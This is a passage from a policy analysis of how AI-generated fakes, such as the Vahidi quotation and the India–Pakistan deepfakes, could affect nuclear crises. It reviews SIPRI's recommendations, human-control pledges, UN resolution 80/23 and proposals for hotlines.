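Fact-checkers had the most success with ordinary methods. Alt News noticed that the lips did not match the words, searched for matching frames and found the original press conference. This works when a forger has reused footage, but it would not work on an entirely invented scene. No deepfake detector can help with a made-up quotation.

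Boulanin and colleagues' other condition was that a forger would need a communication campaign to reach and persuade an audience. This has held up better, but partisans now often run the campaign for free. The Vahidi quotation passed from one account to a bigger one because people at each step wanted it to be true or found it useful. An outsider who plants a fake can rely on people doing this, but can't choose which fake will catch on.

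### Exposure in time, and the effect on leaders

SIPRI's main reassurance was that nuclear-armed states had the intelligence resources to discredit fakes eventually. Outsiders without those resources discredited the main fakes described here, usually within hours or days. But exposure did not always stop fakes from circulating. An AI-made video of Iran attacking an Israeli nuclear site had appeared by 8 March 2026 and was still circulating in late September, when Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Labeled 'Iran Attacks A Nuclear Site On The Israeli Side* (2026) debunked it. The volume of fakes is also a problem. An Indian fact-checker quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* said he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May 2025, the first day of strikes.

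The Vahidi case weakens the reassurance in a different way. Israel has some of the world's most capable intelligence services, yet its prime minister repeated the quotation on the day it appeared. Either nobody asked the services to check it, or their answer came too late or made no difference. Netanyahu had argued for years that Iran wanted a bomb, so he may have used the quotation without caring much where it came from. Outsiders can't tell a leader who believes a fake from one who finds it convenient, though the latter is less likely to launch an attack because of it.

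Some deception is never made public, so fact-checkers don't see it. In 2025, someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his counterparts. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* considers what might follow if an impostor approached officials with access to nuclear controls. A launch order would still need its codes, as SIPRI recognised. But a private call to a foreign minister about another government's intentions has no such protection, and the minister might act on it before anyone else knew about it.

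No public record links any of these fakes to a change in nuclear alert levels. That is some evidence for SIPRI's view that deepfakes alone are unlikely to lead to nuclear use, but there are only a handful of cases, and governments rarely disclose why they acted as they did in a crisis. In most of these cases real missiles were also landing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the fake from the effect of the strikes.

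War games offer some indirect evidence. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put 580 players through a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the team could exploit one in its enemy's. Uncertainty and fear about their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that trusted their ability to hack the enemy were more dangerous because they attacked its forces more aggressively. This goes against Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae's fear that a state unsure of its defences might strike first, but fits their worry about false confidence. However, the players had reason to doubt their computers; they were not shown a forged video of an enemy preparing for war.

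### The dispute over how far the danger has grown

Dumbacher makes the fullest case that the danger has grown. A US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and launch on warning leaves minutes to decide. Officials trying to confirm a warning check satellite data, and they look to foreign leaders' recent statements, foreign news and social media for context. A deepfake among those sources could lead them to mistake a real Russian missile test or Chinese exercise for the start of an attack. She adds that Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes.

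This is a stronger argument than the one about forged orders, because it needs only a plausible error of interpretation. Dumbacher's two real examples, the Zelensky and Putin videos, do little to support it, since neither is known to have misled a government. The Vahidi quotation, which came just over seven months after her essay, is better evidence that fakes reach leaders quickly, but it doesn't show that they affect how people interpret a missile warning. Dumbacher notes that US forces could retaliate even after absorbing an attack, so she wants the United States to put accuracy ahead of speed.

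James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has revived the cold war idea of "catalytic" war, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into fighting each other. He argues that AI gives third parties more ways to do this, including manipulated information. *How AI enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), a viewpoint that appeared on the Genetic Literacy Project, goes further and says that synthetic content often shapes crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. None of the cases above supports that claim, and in most of them it is not known what officials were reading in private.

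In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people already have more false content available than they want, that crude forgeries are enough for those inclined to believe them, and that there is little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive. They were writing about misinformation in general, but the fighting of May 2025 fits their account, since old footage outnumbered AI fakes. Their argument is weaker against the nuclear scenario because it concerns large audiences, while a nuclear crisis may depend on what a few people believe over a short period.

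Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear scholar in New Delhi, takes a position between the two camps. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi 2026) discusses four ways AI could upset deterrence and includes one paragraph on deepfakes, which mentions a fake video of a national leader making a nuclear threat. Sethi considers deterrence partly insulated from AI because no attacker can be certain of destroying all of an enemy's weapons. This uncertainty should also restrain a leader deceived by a fake, who would still expect retaliation after striking first. It would offer less protection if the fake convinced the leader that enemy missiles were already on their way.

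SIPRI itself has shifted its emphasis away from disinformation. Its June 2025 paper on nuclear escalation, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, contains nothing on that subject or on deepfakes. They concentrate on two military uses of AI outside nuclear forces: software that advises commanders, and autonomous systems that could help find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. They keep the 2020 argument about deceiving machines, warning that an adversary could tamper with machine learning systems to make them misjudge threats, but drop the argument about deceiving people with forged video and speech.

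The two subjects may be harder to separate than that suggests. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the advisory software draws on open-source intelligence as well as sensors and databases. Open sources include social media, so the software could use a fake posted there as one input to its assessment, and the commander reading that assessment would not see where the information came from.

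## The measures SIPRI recommended and what states have done

### Measures aimed at fakes

Only two of the measures that Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020 mention deepfakes. One is for states to fund research on systems that can detect deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation. The other is that states might agree not to use AI for certain missions, such as deepfake influence operations and cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command and control.

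SIPRI gave each idea less than a sentence and did not answer the practical questions. Workshop participants from India and Pakistan had worried about the least prepared government, and detection tools would protect it only if the countries that built them shared them. An agreement would bind only the governments that signed it, but the forger in SIPRI's main scenario is an outside state or group, and armed groups don't sign arms control agreements. The closest proposal for dealing with such groups is for nuclear-armed states to jointly research how to stop terrorist organisations from obtaining or misusing some kinds of AI.

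It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had broken such an agreement. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that to verify a ban on fully automated launch systems, inspectors would have to read the computer code in a country's nuclear command system, which no nuclear-armed state was likely to allow. They thought a ban might have to do without verification, as the 1972 treaty against biological weapons does. With deepfakes, investigators would have to establish who made a video, and a government could hire someone else to make it and then deny all knowledge.

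Avin and Amadae paid more attention to the people a campaign might target. Their 2019 chapter includes a table of eight things a nuclear-armed state should protect. These include public opinion and the state's nuclear and military personnel; the other six are systems or procedures. The table gives steps to take in peacetime, when an adversary is probing for weaknesses, and during an attack.

To protect personnel, a state would vet them, train them to recognise the risks and give them security rules to follow at work and at home. It would also offer competitive careers to make it harder for a rival to lure recruits away with other jobs. Supervisors would run routine checks and mock attacks. To protect public opinion, the government would educate people, tell them about the risks, build trust and work with the media. It would also watch for hostile campaigns, if necessary with machine learning,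 and develop the ability to trace them. It would counter and restrict any campaign it found and expose whoever was behind it.

Ukraine's government did some of this in 2022, when it warned of a fake surrender video two weeks before one appeared. But a government that monitors public opinion could mistake honest criticism of its nuclear weapons for a foreign operation, or falsely claim that it is one.

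Because no state can stop others from running such campaigns, Avin and Amadae also called on states to agree to refrain from cyber operations against other countries' nuclear systems and personnel, including broad information campaigns that could affect deterrence. States would start with their allies and then try to include rivals. China, Russia and the United States have different interests, but none would gain from a nuclear war.

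SIPRI preferred this to threatening retaliation, as the United States had done in 2018 when it presented nuclear weapons as a deterrent to cyberattack. Threats had not worked well against spying and other covert action, and a victim might blame the wrong country. A nuclear threat would also create another way for a false alarm to end in disaster. Victims of fakes might blame the wrong country too, since a forger who wanted a war could try to make an operation look like someone else's work.

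### How general safeguards would affect the third-party scenario

Most of the 2020 proposals that could limit the harm from a fake were meant to address false alarms, faulty software and ordinary mistrust. They would take effect at different points in the third-party scenario, in which a faked attack on US soldiers and a faked US nuclear alert lead other nuclear powers to raise their own alert levels.

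A no-first-use policy would take effect earliest in the scenario. If the United States had one and other governments believed it, they would have little reason to expect nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, so the fake alert that followed the attack would be less plausible.

Boulanin and colleagues considered universal no-first-use one of the most effective ways to prevent their escalation scenarios, though some workshop participants, notably from Russia and the United States, disagreed. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that Russia, the United States, Britain or France would adopt the policy. US allies in Europe and East Asia were one obstacle. Another was that statements from China and India, the only two countries with such a policy, had raised doubts about how long they would keep it.

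Next in the chain, other governments decide to believe the fake alert. Boulanin and colleagues recommended that states never launch on the basis of a single source. They also recommended that warning and surveillance systems use several types of sensor and different pattern-recognition algorithms, and that trained analysts check the results against human intelligence. A government that followed this advice would check the video against other evidence before reacting.

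The single-source rule covers launch decisions, but the scenario involves a decision to raise the alert level. A government could follow the rule and still put its missiles on alert because of a video. To prevent this, states would have to apply the same standard of evidence to changes in alert status and make sure that their sources were independent. A fake that spreads on social media may reappear in a news report and then in an intelligence summary, and an analyst could mistake the three for separate confirmation.

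Keeping early warning separate from launch authority would help if the crisis continued past the end of SIPRI's scenario. Only people would connect the two systems, so a false warning could not automatically become a launch order. Boulanin and colleagues also wanted to spread decisions along the chain of command so that several people could stop a mistake. But they warned that human supervision is not a complete safeguard, citing the US Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Poorly trained operators can make serious mistakes, and the separation fails if the people between the two systems have themselves been deceived.

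Lower alert status would give a government that believed a fake more time to discover its mistake before it could launch, though it would not make the fake less convincing. One drawback is that a state whose weapons are off alert has more steps it can take when it feels threatened, and its rivals may see and respond to each one. Boulanin and colleagues thought that Russia and the United States taking their weapons off high alert would be highly positive, but unrealistic at the time.

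States have since shown little interest in doing so. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that countries with launch-on-warning postures appear to hold to them more firmly than before. The United States has claimed that China may be moving towards such a posture, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. New radars could help a government disprove a false report of an attack, but they also allow it to launch before fully checking a warning. Governments in South Asia can have very little time to assess a threat. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

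Points of contact could make a foreign government less likely to react to the fake US alert. Boulanin and colleagues suggested that each state name officials to handle questions about military AI, because responsibility was scattered across ministries and foreigners did not know whom to ask. They had routine policy discussions in mind, but a government worried by a video could use a similar channel to ask whether it was real. A suspicious government might not accept a denial, and both sides would need a way to verify who was speaking, since voices can be faked. Boulanin and colleagues also wanted states to announce exercises and tests that others might misread.

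### Four recommendations and a choice of forum

Boulanin and colleagues ended with four recommendations:

- Governments, companies and independent experts should develop a realistic, shared understanding of the risks.
- States should be more open about their AI strategies, their plans for military AI and the limits they place on AI in nuclear forces.
- Nuclear-armed states should work together on problems such as AI safety, and on uses of AI that would benefit all of them.
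- They should also discuss, and if possible agree on, concrete limits to AI in the nuclear sphere, beginning with fully automated launch systems.

None of these mentions deepfakes, nor does an accompanying chart of 19 possible measures. The fourth recommendation would still offer some protection against them, because the safeguards SIPRI singled out under it include varied sensors and human checks on intelligence.

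Treaties carry the most weight but can take decades to negotiate. A government can adopt its own measures quickly, but a later decision can undo them as fast. Boulanin and colleagues saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise between the two. The only UN body that seemed suitable to them for negotiations was the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security.

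They reached that view largely by ruling out other forums. The Conference on Disarmament needs consensus and had achieved almost nothing in two decades. The UN Disarmament Commission had also struggled to agree on recommendations. Review meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, already had crowded agendas, and the diplomats who attended might lack technical knowledge. The First Committee could set up groups of government experts and draft resolutions for the whole Assembly. Those resolutions are not legally binding, but they can help establish what states regard as acceptable. The committee's main weakness was that delegates usually arrived with positions their governments had already fixed.

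### Promises of human control

States have done most on a different part of SIPRI's agenda, keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. In a joint paper submitted to an NPT review conference in July 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) trace what happened to that wording in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

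In February 2023 the United States drafted a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to support, including a sentence on maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version launched internationally that November omitted the sentence. US officials said that allies thought the subject needed much more discussion. According to SIPRI's October 2025 paper, officials from countries without nuclear weapons feared that the sentence might seem to legitimise using them as long as a human made the decision. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

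The same wording appeared again in September 2024 at the second in a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and stressed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues noted in March 2025 that it was unclear how either country would put this into practice, especially with a new US administration in office. The organisers postponed the third REAIM summit, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

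SIPRI's researchers welcomed these promises but found them too vague. In March 2025 they urged governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop", which means roughly that a person takes part in the decision. They wanted states to specify how much control people must have, and to set clear limits on where and how far they would use AI in nuclear forces. In October Su and colleagues pointed out that no government had fully explained which actions were "critical to informing and executing" a decision. Some governments might require a person to approve each step, while others might let a person supervise a machine and step in when necessary. Even someone with full authority may come to accept a computer's recommendations without question, which is known as automation bias.

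The phrase is even less useful against disinformation, because a president who orders a strike over a forged video is still a human in control. The word "informing" could help if states took it to cover how staff check videos, news reports and intercepted calls before passing them to a leader, but they have not defined it. France, Britain and the United States also said in the 2022 paper that they had procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. This promise is closer to what a deceived leader would need, but it does not commit them to any particular way of checking the evidence.

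### Action at the United Nations

The First Committee took up the subject in 2025, five years after SIPRI recommended that it do so. That autumn it approved two resolutions that the US and Russia opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution on military AI in general passed by 166 votes to 5, and the one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

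The full UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. The vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

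The three countries that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding it. They may have objected less to the principle than to having other states impose it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, but still considers it a useful basis for further talks. The First Committee did produce an agreed text, as SIPRI had said it could, but without the support of the countries whose conduct the text concerns.

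Resolution 80/23 deals with AI inside command systems, and its title does not cover fake videos that reach a leader through television or a telephone call.

Countries without nuclear weapons also raised concerns about AI before the 2026 NPT review conference. In 2023 Austria and others warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation". In April 2025 a paper from a group called the Stockholm Initiative listed design flaws, biased data and malicious use among the possible causes of a dangerous misinterpretation. Malicious use could include deepfakes, but the paper was about emerging technologies in general. The NPT is also poorly suited to dealing with fakes in South Asia, because neither India nor Pakistan belongs to it.

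### China's position

China supports human control in principle but has been cautious about joint texts. It was not among the nine states that opposed resolution 80/23, so on RSIS's account it must have abstained. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China said that countries should never use the technology to start a war or pursue hegemony. On 27 November 2025 the government published its first arms control white paper with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI.

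Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, explains that Beijing blames the growing danger more on the unilateral behaviour of certain countries than on the technologies. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more direct about disinformation than the official commitments are. He warns that it could leave decision-makers unable to tell truth from falsehood in a crisis, and that data poisoning could corrupt the AI systems meant to help them sort information.

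Jiang wants the Chinese and US leaders to reaffirm their 2024 statement and discuss what each means by human control. Their officials would also examine how control could be lost, including through interference by third parties. He proposes that the two countries explore a pledge not to poison data or launch cyberattacks against AI in each other's nuclear command systems. This proposal revives part of the agreement that Boulanin and colleagues suggested in 2020, but leaves out influence operations that use deepfakes.

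He also reports that some Chinese experts argue for no-first-use because a country that never intends to strike first can have a simpler command system and faces less pressure to decide quickly. That would help a government faced with a fake, provided it was confident its weapons would survive an attack.

### Hotlines and SIPRI's current advice

Su and colleagues' October 2025 review of existing and possible measures lists no agreement or hotline specifically for disinformation. The Moscow–Washington hotline dates from 1963, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a link for cyber incidents. Leaders could use a general hotline to deny a fake, if they trusted each other enough to call. Su and colleagues suggest new bilateral hotlines for AI-related military operations, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. Jiang also wants new hotlines for extreme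 situations, such as a nuclear strike or an attack that has cut off power and communications.

SIPRI held another workshop in September 2025, with participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It used three scenarios to explore whether military AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation or worsens old ones. In October its researchers advised against trying to create a special forum for AI and nuclear weapons, because they considered it unrealistic given the distrust between the major powers. They recommended smaller steps through existing meetings, including REAIM, and named a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as one achievable goal.

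Su and colleagues also returned briefly to fakes, which SIPRI's June 2025 paper had left out. They cited the deepfakes of the India–Pakistan fighting as a sign that disinformation could have nuclear consequences even where the weapons themselves contain no AI. They suggested teaching diplomats and military officers to detect AI-generated content, and called for systematic research into how such episodes affect escalation. Such training would help less with an invented quotation, such as the one attributed to Iran's Ahmad Vahidi ten months later.
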